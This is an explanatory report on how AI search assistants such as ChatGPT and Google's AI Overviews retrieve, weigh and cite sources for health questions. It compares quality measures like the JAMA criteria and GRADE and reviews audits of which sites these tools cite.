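# How AI Search Assistants Weigh Sources When Answering Health Questions

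## What happens when someone asks a search-grounded assistant about their health?

A search-grounded assistant is a chatbot or search summary that retrieves web pages and uses them to write its answer. Examples include ChatGPT with web search on and Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary shown above its ordinary search results. Both use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds documents relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input before the model generates an answer. The software therefore does most of the choosing among sources, which an ordinary search engine leaves to the reader. On a medical question, those sources range from clinical guidelines (recommendations for care that a health body or professional society issues after reviewing the evidence) to a stranger's forum post.

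Many Americans now get health information from AI chatbots. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 34% said they use chatbots for at least one health purpose (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, got 32% when it asked in February and March about the past year only. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports a lower figure from a late 2025 survey, one in four adults, or over 66 million people. The polling company YouGov found that only 8% of people go to a chatbot first, though even fewer, 5%, start with social media.

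These surveys count deliberate use, so they miss much of people's exposure to AI answers. In KFF's poll, 68% of adults had looked for health information through a search engine, where an AI summary may appear unrequested. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reported that 60% of US adults read AI Overviews. AI Overviews have 2.5 billion monthly users worldwide, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026). *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 OpenAI figure that nearly a third of ChatGPT's 800 million users ask health questions each week.

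A health question is high-stakes when a poor answer can do real harm. Agnoli and colleagues sorted 3,611 test questions by that risk. They rated a question high-risk if the right answer was to seek emergency care, or if a thin answer could omit something the person needed to decide. They rated it low-risk if a poor answer would be generic or ill-suited to the setting rather than immediately dangerous. Google labels queries where information quality is critically important "Your Money or Your Life", and in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) it promises "an even higher bar" for sources on them. Whether anyone is likely to catch a mistake also matters. KFF found that 58% of people who used AI for physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, while Gallup found that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit because of AI advice.

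"What should someone with pancreatic cancer eat?" is a high-stakes question. The pancreas makes enzymes that break down food, so people with the disease often digest fat badly and lose weight. Advice that leads them to eat fewer calories can leave them too weak for treatment. AI Overviews have given wrong advice on this subject.

### From one question to several searches

The system first has to decide whether to search or summarise at all. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries on all kinds of topics over 40 days. An AI Overview appeared for 64.7% of the queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest, so the full question about pancreatic cancer is probably more likely to get one than the bare phrase "pancreatic cancer diet". OpenAI's developer guide, *Web search*, explains that the company's models can choose for themselves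 whether to search. If the model does not search, its answer comes from its training alone, and the quality of sources on the live web does not affect it.

If the model does search, it usually rewrites the question first. Google calls its version "query fan-out" in its guide for website owners. The model generates several related queries and runs them at the same time. In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might lead to searches for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". The pancreatic cancer question might likewise become "pancreatic cancer diet", "foods to avoid with pancreatic cancer" and "pancreatic enzyme supplements".

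Those small changes of wording affect which pages the search finds. A search for foods to avoid favours pages that list forbidden foods, whether or not the restrictions are sound, and a medical query with an equivalent of "without chemicals" would lead straight to alternative medicine. Google acknowledges in its account of AI Mode, its conversational search, that asking why an iguana is a good pet may bring a different answer from asking why it isn't. Rewriting can also drop details. If a daughter writes that her father has lost ten kilos since surgery and the query keeps only the name of his disease, even an excellent page may be about a patient in a different situation.

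The rewritten query could also favor higher-quality sources, for example by including the word "guideline" or the name of a cancer institute. The model may also search more than once. AWS's *Web Search*, the documentation for Amazon's search tool, describes a loop in which the model rewrites its query using what it has found and searches again.

### The pages in the running

Jacques and colleagues sorted the health pages that ChatGPT cited into eight kinds: medical institutions, government resources, professional associations, peer-reviewed journals, encyclopedias, news media, commercial health sites and the websites of individual practices. Clinical guidelines come mostly from the associations and public bodies. User-generated content, meaning forum posts, videos and social media posts published without editorial review, is not one of the eight kinds but does appear in searches.

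For the diet question, a guideline offers recommendations that experts have tied to evidence, written for clinicians. Hospital and government pages often give similar advice in plain words. A journal article may report one trial of one supplement, and an encyclopedia entry may cover the whole disease with a few lines on food. Commercial health publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, which usually earn their money from advertising, tend to have a page built around the exact question people type. On a forum or in a video, a patient describes which foods they could keep down during chemotherapy, which can be useful but can also be quite wrong for someone else.

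Not every web page can be used in an AI answer. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* describes a control, which Google began testing in 2026, that lets a site withdraw from AI answers without affecting its place in ordinary results. A good medical publisher could therefore be absent from AI answers for non-medical reasons. Developers who build on OpenAI's tool can also allow or block up to 100 web domains. For a question about the diabetes drug semaglutide, OpenAI's example allows PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov, the World Health Organization, the US CDC and the FDA, and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia.

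A filter like that is the bluntest form of source weighting, since a page off the list has no influence. But the same list applied to pancreatic cancer would exclude every hospital website and patient charity along with the forums. Google's consumer products tend to include a wider range of sources. Google's guide mentions blogs, videos and forum discussions as material for AI answers, and PPC Land's *Google adds 5 outbound link features to AI Mode and AI Overviews* (2026) reports a May 2026 update that gives more prominence to first-hand perspectives from public discussions.

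### Why a forum post can score as well as a guideline

To find candidates quickly, many retrieval systems compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, that a neural network computes from a piece of text. Training pushes the network to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. Each list then works like an arrow pointing in some direction, and the software checks how closely the question's arrow lines up with each passage's arrow. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

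similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's list of numbers and d is the document's. The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the arrows, so only their direction affects the score. The score is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common.

A simplified embedding with three numbers shows what goes wrong. The first number measures how much a text concerns pancreatic cancer, the second how much it concerns eating, and the third its tone, positive if clinical and negative if chatty. The numbers in real embeddings don't have such clear labels, and these values are invented. The question gets 3, 4 and 0.

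| Text | Numbers | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline passage on diet | 4, 4, 1 | 0.97 |
| Forum post on diet | 3, 4, −1 | 0.98 |
| Hospital page on pancreatic surgery | 4, 0, 1 | 0.58 |

The forum post scores slightly higher than the guideline. Tone is the number that distinguishes the two sources, but the question has a zero for tone, so tone drops out of the numerator. It affects only the arrow lengths, where plus one and minus one count the same. The measure correctly ranks the page about surgery lower, but it can't show which source is right.

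Real forum posts may have a further advantage, because a worried relative's post resembles a worried relative's question, while the guideline may use terms like "exocrine insufficiency". Google says its systems handle synonyms and general meanings, so technical vocabulary won't necessarily keep the guideline from being found. But matching by meaning still matches by topic, so two passages that give opposite advice about fat can be rated very similar because they share their subject and nearly all their words.

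Assistants seldom choose sources on similarity alone. The patent *Generative summaries for search results* describes selecting documents using both "query-dependent" measures, such as how well a page fits the question, and "query-independent" measures, which stay the same whatever the question. A publisher's reputation fits naturally in the second group. Google says that its AI features draw on its core ranking systems, which it built to favour reliable pages. Even so, Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews were missing from the first page of ordinary results for the same query. Fan-out plausibly explains part of the gap, since some of those pages may have ranked well for searches the user never typed.

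Many systems then add a reranking step, in which a slower model reads the question together with each candidate and reorders the list before the answering model reads it. This catches errors that embedding search misses, such as a page about pancreatitis retrieved for a question about cancer. But developers commonly train rerankers to judge relevance, and a confident forum reply can seem to answer the question more directly than a guideline full of conditions. Designers who want the ranking to take publishers into account can add a reliability prior, a number fixed in advance for each type of source that moves its documents up or down.

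### What reaches the model

The model often receives only part of a page. Amazon's tool returns a title, an address and a snippet of text for each result, and a separate operation fetches more. OpenAI's reasoning models can open a page and search within it, and developers set the amount of search material the model receives to low, medium or high. At this stage, it helps if a page has a short passage that answers the question by itself.

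Guidelines are at some disadvantage when the model sees only a snippet, because the snippet can omit the conditions attached to their advice. "Limit fat" might be sensible advice for a patient with a particular symptom who is waiting for enzyme treatment, but bad advice without that context. The author's name, the date and the references may also be at the top or bottom of the page, outside the chosen passage. The model then has to infer who wrote the text, when, and on what evidence from little more than a title and a web address.

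The question and the passages now go into the model as one long input, and it writes the answer a piece at a time. In the basic design, no separate step gives each page a weight. How much a passage shapes the answer depends on tendencies the model picked up in training, which compete with what it already learned about pancreatic cancer. Developers can adjust those tendencies. Google says it rewarded AI Mode during training for statements that are likely to be accurate and are supported by the retrieved material.

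However, an answer supported by the retrieved material can still be wrong if the material is wrong. Google warns that when the vast majority of web content takes one view, AI Mode's responses may reflect that imbalance. If eight wellness sites recommend cutting out sugar and fat and one cancer centre recommends eating whatever keeps weight on, a model that goes by the number of pages will give the wrong advice.

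### Retrieved, relied on, cited

The links under an answer result from a separate decision and don't record how the assistant reached it, though people often read them that way. Retrieval determines which pages the model could use, reliance concerns which of them changed the answer, and citation determines which of them the reader sees. OpenAI's tool lets developers request the complete list of addresses the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. xAI, which makes the Grok models, lets developers turn off inline citations and still receive the sources that came up in the search. Neither list shows which pages the model relied on, because a model can open a page and not use it.

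A system can also add citations after it has written the answer. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes systems that produce text and citation markers together from systems that finish a draft and then add or check citations. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* documents a tool of the second type. A developer submits a finished answer and reference texts, and the tool returns a support score between 0 and 1 along with citations for individual claims. The patent also covers linking part of a summary to a document after determining that the document verifies that part. These documents show what is possible, but Google has not published the exact order of steps behind AI Overviews, so they don't establish what happens on a given search. Google does say that AI Mode finds more supporting pages while it generates the response.

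Researchers disagree about whether assistants should add citations while writing an answer or afterwards. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) warns that citing afterwards raises the risk of a mismatch between answer and source, because the model wrote the answer independently of the citations. Saxena and colleagues tested both approaches on four datasets, and their human raters found every claim properly backed in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards, against 69% with citations added during writing. The results were more mixed in a fact-checking test, where citations added during writing were correct 94% of the time but covered only 27% of the sources they should have included, while citations added afterwards scored about 75% on both measures. Nearly all of these trials used one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the percentages are weak evidence of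 how current products perform.

Neither measure shows what the model relied on. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes post-hoc methods that try to determine this directly by tracing a sentence back to its source through signals inside the model, such as its attention patterns. These methods require extra computation. Comparing only the finished text with candidate pages is easier, but it shows only whether some page agrees with the sentence.

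Suppose an assistant includes "eat small meals often" in its draft because a forum post with that advice was well worded. If a separate step adds citations afterwards, it may find the same advice on a hospital page and link to that instead. This does no harm, because the hospital page supports the sentence. But the same step would also find a link for "avoid all fat" if just one page in the pool recommended it.

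## What makes one health source better than another?

Anyone who wants an assistant to favour better pages has to define "better" in terms that a person or a program can check. Health researchers have several ways to measure quality, most of them much older than AI search. These measures differ mainly in whether they apply to a whole publisher, one page or one claim.

| Yardstick | What it judges | What it asks |
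|---|---|---|
| HONcode | Publisher | Does the site follow eight rules of conduct? |
| JAMA criteria | Page | Can a reader see the author, sources, funding and date? |
| DISCERN | Page | Does the page help a patient choose a treatment? |
| Google's rater guidelines | Page, partly through the reputation of its site and author | Does the page do its job, and does it deserve trust? |
| GRADE | Claim | How certain is the evidence from all the relevant studies? |

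### A seal for publishers

HONcode was a seal of approval for health websites. The non-profit Health on the Net Foundation awarded it for a year at a time to sites that followed all eight of its principles, according to *The Readability and Quality of Web-Based Patient Information on Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma*. The principles covered medical authority, support for the patient's relationship with their doctor ("complementarity"), confidentiality, attribution of sources, evidence for claims ("justifiability"), transparency, funding and advertising. The same paper reports that many studies linked the seal to more accurate information. The rules may not be the reason, since publishers who applied every year may have been careful anyway.

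Researchers liked the HONcode seal because they only had to look for it. For *Misinformation of COVID-19 on the Internet*, they downloaded HONcode's software and searched each link for the seal. The Health On the Net Foundation permanently closed the scheme in December 2022. The Australasian Menopause Society, which was accredited for 17 years, still states on its page *HON Affiliation* that it follows the HONcode principles, but the foundation no longer checks whether it does.

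Researchers who want a HONcode score today have to apply the principles themselves. Agnoli and colleagues wrote a program that scores pages on two of them, authority and complementarity. They dropped attribution because it duplicated one of the JAMA criteria, and justifiability because they couldn't code it reliably. The automated score therefore leaves out the principle closest to whether a page's medical claims are right, which is what a patient would most want to know.

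### Checklists for pages

The JAMA criteria take their name from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Researchers usually cite an editorial there by Silberg, Lundberg and Musacchio (1997), *Assessing, controlling, and assuring the quality of medical information on the Internet*. A page earns one point for each of four things:

- **Authorship:** it names its authors, with their affiliations and credentials.
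- **Attribution:** it lists its sources.
- **Disclosure:** it states who owns and funds it, and any conflicts of interest.
- **Currency:** it shows when the publisher posted and updated it.

A coder with no medical training can check all four criteria quickly, which probably explains some of their popularity. But a page can meet all four and still give bad advice.

DISCERN takes much more work to use. *The DISCERN Handbook* (Charnock, 1998) sets out 15 questions, each scored from 1 to 5, followed by an overall rating. The first eight cover reliability, such as whether the page has clear aims, gives its sources and date, and notes uncertainty. The other seven cover whether it explains how each treatment works, its benefits and risks, what would happen without it, and how it affects quality of life. A page on pancreatic cancer and diet would lose points if it recommended enzyme capsules without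 explaining what happens to people who don't take them.

DISCERN's developers tested a draft on leaflets about heart attacks, endometriosis and chronic fatigue syndrome, chosen because the evidence on them varied. They then piloted the final version with 13 members of self-help groups and 15 information providers, so it doesn't depend on medical expertise. The tradeoff is that DISCERN can't judge whether the underlying evidence is accurate, because that would mean checking other sources. In one of the handbook's invented examples, a publication promises information on treating AIDS but discusses only vitamins. It gets a partial score, not the lowest, for achieving its aims. Questions about balance and alternative treatments would lower its total, but no question directly covers whether following the advice could be fatal.

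Google's guidelines tell its search raters, the people who assess search results, to expect accuracy and agreement with well-established expert consensus on "Your Money or Your Life" topics such as health. Raters consider a page's experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust, and trust matters most. They also look up what independent experts think of the publisher, because a site's description of itself may be flattering. Health advice that contradicts expert consensus and could cause serious harm gets the lowest rating, even on a site that looks official. Advertising alone doesn't lower a page's rating.

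These guidelines come closer than the JAMA criteria to assessing whether a page is right, but raters must find out for themselves what the consensus is. Google uses the resulting ratings to help evaluate its ranking systems, but Tucker (2023), writing for Google's search quality team, says that they "don't directly influence ranking".

### Grades for claims

Doctors and guideline writers instead start from the studies behind a claim. The evidence hierarchy ranks types of study by how well they rule out other explanations. Expert opinion and reports of single patients are at the bottom. Observational studies, which compare people who happened to get a treatment with people who didn't, rank higher, and randomised trials rank higher still. Systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, are usually at the top. Randomisation matters so much because patients who choose to take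 a supplement may be fitter or richer than those who don't. If chance decides who takes it, the two groups will be alike on average, even in ways nobody measured.

GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation, turns this hierarchy into a procedure. A panel picks a question and an outcome, such as whether enzyme capsules slow weight loss in people with pancreatic cancer, and collects the relevant studies. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" certainty and evidence from observational studies usually starts at "low". The panel then lowers the rating for any of five problems:

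- flaws in how researchers ran the studies
- results that conflict with each other
- patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in the question
- too little data for a precise estimate
- signs that researchers left unfavourable results unpublished

The panel can also raise the rating of observational evidence, for example when the effect is very large or when bigger doses have bigger effects. The final rating is high, moderate, low or very low certainty. If the only evidence on enzyme capsules came from three small randomised trials that disagreed, the panel might take off one level for imprecision and one for inconsistency, ending at low. Low certainty means that further research could well change the estimate, not that the treatment fails.

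The strength of a recommendation is a separate judgement, which also depends on the treatment's harms, its cost and what patients want. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) indicates that strength through its choice of verb. In its 2018 guideline on pancreatic cancer, NICE tells clinicians to "offer" enzyme capsules to people with tumours that surgeons can't remove, but only to "consider" them before and after an operation. An assistant that summarises both as "doctors recommend enzymes" omits the difference in strength that the panel meant to convey.

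GRADE is the only one of these measures that directly assesses the evidence for a claim, but it is the hardest to use on the web. Applying it requires experts and a thorough search for studies, and few pages for patients show grades. Some experimental ranking systems are designed to apply the evidence hierarchy automatically, but a program that counts names, dates and links is far easier to build.

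### What visible markers reward

Ranking sources by counting markers can produce odd results, as figures from Jacques and colleagues show. They coded 615 sources that ChatGPT cited for 100 common health questions in January 2026, recording whether each page had a medical review statement and a recent date, among other things.

| Type of publisher | States medical review | Dated 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
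| Commercial health sites | 71.1% | 18.4% |
| Medical institutions | 49.5% | 41.0% |
| Government resources | 13.4% | 50.4% |
| Peer-reviewed journals | 11.4% | 2.9% |
| Individual practices | 4.1% | 61.6% |

Ranking sources by how often their pages include references gives another order. Every Wikipedia page had references, as did 80.0% of journal pages, but only 13.3% of pages from medical institutions such as Mayo Clinic did. A scorer would therefore rank commercial publishers first if it counted review statements, Wikipedia first if it counted references, and local dentists' pages first if it counted recent dates.

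The journals' scores are the clearest sign that something is wrong with the scoring. Expert review before publication defines a peer-reviewed journal, yet hardly any of these pages carry a statement of medical review, presumably because their readers take it for granted. Dates are similarly misleading, because a journal article normally keeps its original date, while a clinic can put a new date on a page without changing much else. The study's oldest category also combined pages from before 2020 with undated pages.

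Jacques and colleagues suggest that commercial publishers use visible signals to make up for their lack of institutional backing, and that some may do so deliberately to influence readers and ranking software. This is plausible, but the study looked only at pages ChatGPT had cited. Without uncited pages for comparison, it can't show that the signals helped pages get cited. The "commercial" category is also broad. It includes both the MSD Manuals, which are medical reference works, and the brand sites for Listerine and Tylenol.

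If applied strictly, the authorship criterion would fail nearly every cited page, including most from hospitals and health ministries, because only 7.0% named an author with credentials. Agnoli and colleagues avoided this by passing any page from 476 organisations linked by MedlinePlus, the US National Library of Medicine's site for patients. This is a sensible fix, but it means the criterion assesses the publisher rather than the individual page.

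In the same study, Agnoli and colleagues compared the scores of the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews with how well the Overviews met physicians' standards of accuracy and completeness. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation was 0.10 for the HONcode score and −0.05 for the JAMA criteria. Both are close to zero. They are indirect evidence about the pages, because an Overview can misuse a good source, but they give designers no reason to expect that rewarding pages with more JAMA markers would improve answers.

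### Scoring three pages on one question

Suppose an assistant retrieves three pages for the question "What should someone with pancreatic cancer eat?" The pages are invented, but their JAMA scores follow the rules in Agnoli and colleagues' program.

The first page is a PDF guideline from a government health body on the MedlinePlus list. It advises patients to take enzyme capsules with meals and not to cut out fat. It passes the authorship check because of its publisher, and it has a date on the cover. It fails on disclosure because the panel members' interests are in a separate file. It also fails on attribution, despite its 200 references, because the program can't detect reference headings or links in PDFs and always gives PDFs a zero.

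The second is an article on a commercial health site, which tells patients to avoid fatty food. A named dietitian has reviewed it, and it has numbered references, a link to an advertising policy and a recent date, so it gets full marks.

The third is a forum thread in which a patient says that taking capsules with the first bite of every meal stopped his weight loss. Nobody gives credentials or discloses anything. But each post has a date, and the thread links to two outside pages, which is enough to meet the attribution standard.

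Suppose a panel using GRADE has rated the evidence for the capsules as low, for the reasons given earlier, and the evidence for avoiding fat as very low, because it comes from observational studies of people with a different disease.

| Page | Authorship | Attribution | Disclosure | Currency | JAMA total | GRADE certainty for the main advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Low |
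| Commercial article | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Very low |
| Forum thread | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Low |

The article with the weakest evidence scores well above the other sources on the JAMA criteria, and the guideline only ties with the forum. A human coder would have noticed the guideline's 200 references, but the guideline would still have scored one point lower than the article.

GRADE rates the forum post and the guideline equally for a better reason. It rates the evidence for a claim, and both make the same claim, so it doesn't matter that a stranger wrote the post. For the same reason, the whole thread can't have a single grade. If the next reply recommends apricot kernels, which can cause cyanide poisoning, that would be a separate claim under GRADE, and an assistant using the thread would need to treat it as one.

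### The case against a fixed order of sources

An alternative to scoring sources is to rank them by type, with guidelines at the top, then hospitals and journals, then commercial publishers, and forums at the bottom. This would handle the three pages above quite well, but there are several reasons to be wary of it.

Guidelines go out of date. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents not to give peanuts to babies at high risk of allergy until age three. It dropped that advice in 2008, and in 2015 a randomised trial found that eating peanut from infancy cut peanut allergy by about 80% in high-risk children. US guidelines now recommend introducing peanut early. A ranking that always put guidelines first would have put harmful advice on top for several years, and old copies of the advice can stay online long after the academy dropped it.

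Guideline bodies also disagree with each other. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends a mammogram every two years from age 40 to 74. The American Cancer Society recommends one every year from 45 to 54, and England's health service invites women every three years, starting at around 50. These bodies have access to much the same trials. Much of their disagreement is about how to weigh lives saved against false alarms, unnecessary treatment and cost, so ranking sources by type of publisher can't settle it. The patient usually needs to know which rules apply where she lives.

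AI Overviews may be weak at giving advice that fits local guidelines. In Agnoli and colleagues' test, they did worst on the "global health" questions, some of which call for such advice. They earned 19.5% of the available points for accuracy and completeness on those questions, compared with 39.3% overall. However, the researchers ran every search with US settings, which may have made those questions harder than they would be for someone searching from the relevant country.

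Governments can also change official health advice for political reasons. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its web page on autism and vaccines. The agency had previously told readers that vaccines don't cause autism, but now called that "not an evidence-based claim". Large studies in several countries had found no link, and no new study had overturned them. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, said he had ordered the change. An automated scorer could easily miss such a change. For instance, Agnoli and colleagues' authority rule passes any page with a US government address, so the rewritten page would score the same on authority as the old one, and its newer date might raise its score on other measures.

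Forums also contain information that clinical guidelines lack. People with long COVID were comparing their symptoms online in the spring of 2020, months before NICE published its first guideline on the condition that December. An assistant that ignored forums would have had little to tell them. Even for well-studied diseases, clinical guidelines rarely describe what a treatment is like from day to day or how other people fit it around a job. Google's rater guidelines count a sincere forum discussion about coping with liver cancer treatment as valuable, but leave treatment options and life expectancy to experts. They also accept other mothers' tips on arranging pillows for sleep in late pregnancy, but call for expert advice on which sleeping pills are safe.

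These are good reasons to match the source to the question instead of using a rigid ranking, but they don't show that all sources deserve equal weight. A patient's account can help show what nausea is like, but it is poor evidence about whether a drug prevents it. The peanut episode doesn't favour forums or commercial sites either, since it took a randomised trial to show how much introducing peanut early helps.

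*When fluency outpaces provenance* (Peng and Feng, 2026) separates three questions about a cited source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation and intended action. Judging adequacy means looking at the study design, the date, the population and the standing of the institution. The framework is conceptual and nobody has tested it yet, but it explains how a genuine guideline can be the wrong source, for instance because it is ten years old or covers a different country.

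An assistant could use guidelines as its default for medical claims and depart from them when a newer guideline exists, the patient lives outside the area the guideline covers, or one medical body has broken with the others without new evidence. Comparing medical bodies only helps if they reached their conclusions independently. Peng and Feng point out that repeating a claim doesn't corroborate it, so ten sites that copy the CDC count as one source.

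Matching sources to the question is harder for the software than using a fixed list, because it has to work out what kind of question it has received. "What should my father eat?" could call for a guideline on enzyme capsules, a hospital's advice on keeping weight on, and another patient's account of which foods still tasted normal during chemotherapy. A good answer might use all three, as long as the reader can tell which parts are based on trials and which on one person's experience.

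## Which sources do AI search tools cite for health questions?

When ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews answer health questions in English, about two-thirds of their citations lead to government bodies, hospitals, journals, and health charities or professional associations. Most of the rest lead to commercial health publishers. ChatGPT also cites Wikipedia fairly often, and AI Overviews cite YouTube. These figures come from audits, in which researchers send an assistant a set of questions and record the links it shows. The links don't establish which pages the assistant relied on.

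### ChatGPT and other chatbots

Jacques and colleagues drew their 100 questions at random from HealthSearchQA, a collection of 3,173 health questions that Google researchers gathered from search suggestions. One coder typed each question into a new chat with ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and asked for sources with links. The team reports that 75.7% of the 615 citations went to established institutions, but it counts Wikipedia and news outlets as institutions. Without them, the share is about 64%. Wikipedia was the most cited source, with 66 citations, followed by Mayo Clinic with 61 and Cleveland Clinic with 60. Healthline, the most cited commercial publisher, had 17.

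The websites of individual practices received 11.9% of the citations, nearly as many as the commercial publishers' 12.4%. Those 73 citations went to 69 different sites. Few of these dentists and physiotherapists are widely known, so ChatGPT probably found many of the sites because they had a page on a narrow topic. The category also included a few businesses that aren't practices, such as a site called Korean Cosmetics.

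*Sources of Truth* (Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit, compares the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity (a chatbot built around web search) and Google's AI Overviews. In June and July 2026, annotators asked each product 20 routine mental health questions in English, such as how doctors diagnose depression or what side effects antidepressants have. They asked each question ten times per product, adding "List your Sources." half of the time.

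| Type of source | ChatGPT | Perplexity | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government and public health | 26.4% | 20.9% | 14.2% |
| Journals and universities | 22.3% | 24.3% | 18.0% |
| Non-profit hospitals | 9.1% | 15.1% | 15.4% |
| Charities and professional associations | 10.0% | 19.0% | 17.4% |
| Commercial health sites | 22.7% | 18.0% | 25.7% |
| Encyclopedias | 6.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Social media and video | 1.5% | 1.0% | 8.2% |

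The first four rows add up to about 68% for ChatGPT, 79% for Perplexity and 65% for AI Overviews. The ChatGPT total is close to the 64% in Jacques and colleagues' audit, even though the two teams used different questions, different versions of ChatGPT and slightly different categories.

The table may make ChatGPT look more commercial than it usually is, because every citation counts equally and a few of ChatGPT's answers had very long lists of links. Its typical answer cited about as many sources as the other products' answers did, ten to twelve, but those few answers raised its average to 32. The ten longest lists were all in answers to questions about medication or treatment guidelines. Medication questions also had the largest share of commercial sources, 33.7%, many of them pages on drugs.com and GoodRx.

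Researchers have studied Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini chatbot less. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) tested both, along with ChatGPT and Perplexity, on 712 questions about health, politics and the environment. The 257 health questions were ones people had asked AI search tools, such as whether two medicines are safe to take together. Across the four products, 11.6% of the health answers cited no sources, about twice the rate for politics. None of these audits covers Anthropic's Claude.

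Allaham and Diakopoulos found that, across all three topics, government sites received a third of the citations that went to the 25 most cited sites. But those 25 sites account for only 23.8% of all citations, and 59.1% of the sites on the full list appear just once. A list of an assistant's most cited sources can therefore look excellent even though most of the assistant's citations go to other sites.

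They also ran the text of the cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. Of the pages it could read, Pangram classed about 16% as AI-generated. The true share may be higher, since Pangram missed 31% of articles from news sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. Jacques and colleagues got 22.6% with a different detector, which could classify only half of their health pages. An AI-written page may be accurate, but it is weak support for an AI-written answer because both may repeat the same mistake from similar training data.

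### Google's AI Overviews

Agnoli and colleagues took their 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI built to test its models. They sent the questions to Google over three days in September 2026 and got an AI Overview for 96.4% of them. They compared the pages each Overview cited with only the first five ordinary results, because earlier research suggests that people rarely read further down.

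The Overviews cited only 44.4% of those top-five results, even though Overviews with any citations had 8.5 on average. Agnoli and colleagues conclude that the Overviews favour commercial publishers over hospitals and government services. The percentages for individual sites support this conclusion, but the raw counts suggest a weaker preference.

| Site | Citations in AI Overviews | Places in the top five |
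|---|---|---|
| US National Institutes of Health | 2,965 (12.5%) | 1,748 (12.1%) |
| Cleveland Clinic | 1,119 (4.7%) | 1,158 (8.0%) |
| Mayo Clinic | 929 (3.9%) | 839 (5.8%) |
| Britain's National Health Service | 364 (1.5%) | 442 (3.1%) |
| WebMD | 471 (2.0%) | 200 (1.4%) |
| Healthline | 416 (1.8%) | 181 (1.3%) |

The Overviews cited Mayo Clinic more often than the top five results listed it, although its share fell. Cleveland Clinic's count hardly changed, while WebMD's and Healthline's more than doubled. So the Overviews mostly kept the big American hospitals and added commercial pages, though the National Health Service fell in both count and share. Some of this would happen with any list longer than five. Google's ordinary results might also include WebMD in sixth or seventh place, and a comparison with the first eight or nine results would have shown whether they do.

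The pages cited in AI Overviews scored lower than the top five search results on four of the six quality measures from the JAMA and HONcode criteria, but the differences were small, at most 0.19 standard deviations. The largest difference was in authority. On average, 59% of the pages an Overview cited had an institutional publisher or a named author or reviewer with credentials, compared with 64% of the top five. For disclosure of funding and interests, the figures were 32% and 35%. These scores also have little connection with the accuracy of the answers, so differences of this size are a poor reason to avoid AI Overviews.

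Overviews with no citations are a better reason for concern. They made up 9.4% of all Overviews and 17.6% of those for high-risk questions. Many of these questions were long. Among single questions of 44 words or fewer, 5.8% of Overviews had no citations, rising to 7.5% for high-risk questions. A three-sentence description of a relative's symptoms is therefore more likely to get an answer with no sources to check than a short search such as "stroke symptoms".

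Agnoli and colleagues left out videos and couldn't retrieve most Reddit and Quora threads, so their audit covers little user-generated content. The best-known figure on that comes from SE Ranking, a search-marketing firm. In December 2025, it ran 50,807 German health queries from Berlin and collected 465,823 citations from AI Overviews. *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites* (Deda, 2026) reports that YouTube received the most citations (4.43%), followed by the public broadcaster NDR (3.04%) and the MSD Manuals (2.08%). Only about 34% of citations went to sources that the firm classed as more reliable. SE Ranking sells tools for tracking a company's visibility in AI answers, so it benefits if publishers worry about who gets cited. Its counts may still be right, but its reliability categories deserve closer scrutiny.

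YouTube ranks first partly because SE Ranking counted all of YouTube as one source and each hospital as a separate one, though hospitals publish videos there too. Of the 25 most cited videos, 24 came from hospitals, clinics and other medical channels. But those 25 make up less than 1% of the YouTube links, and the firm didn't check the others.

The study followed a Guardian investigation into wrong advice in AI Overviews. Deda reports that Google accused the newspaper of taking many examples out of context and said its own summaries are overwhelmingly accurate and cite reputable sites. Search Engine Journal's *Google Health AI Overviews Cite YouTube More Than Any Hospital Site* adds that the company stressed its continuing work on quality. SE Ranking's data give some support to Google's claim that it cites reputable sites. SE Ranking rated all of the ten most cited sites except YouTube as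 medium, high or very high in trustworthiness, and those nine were also among the ten most frequent sites in Google's ordinary results.

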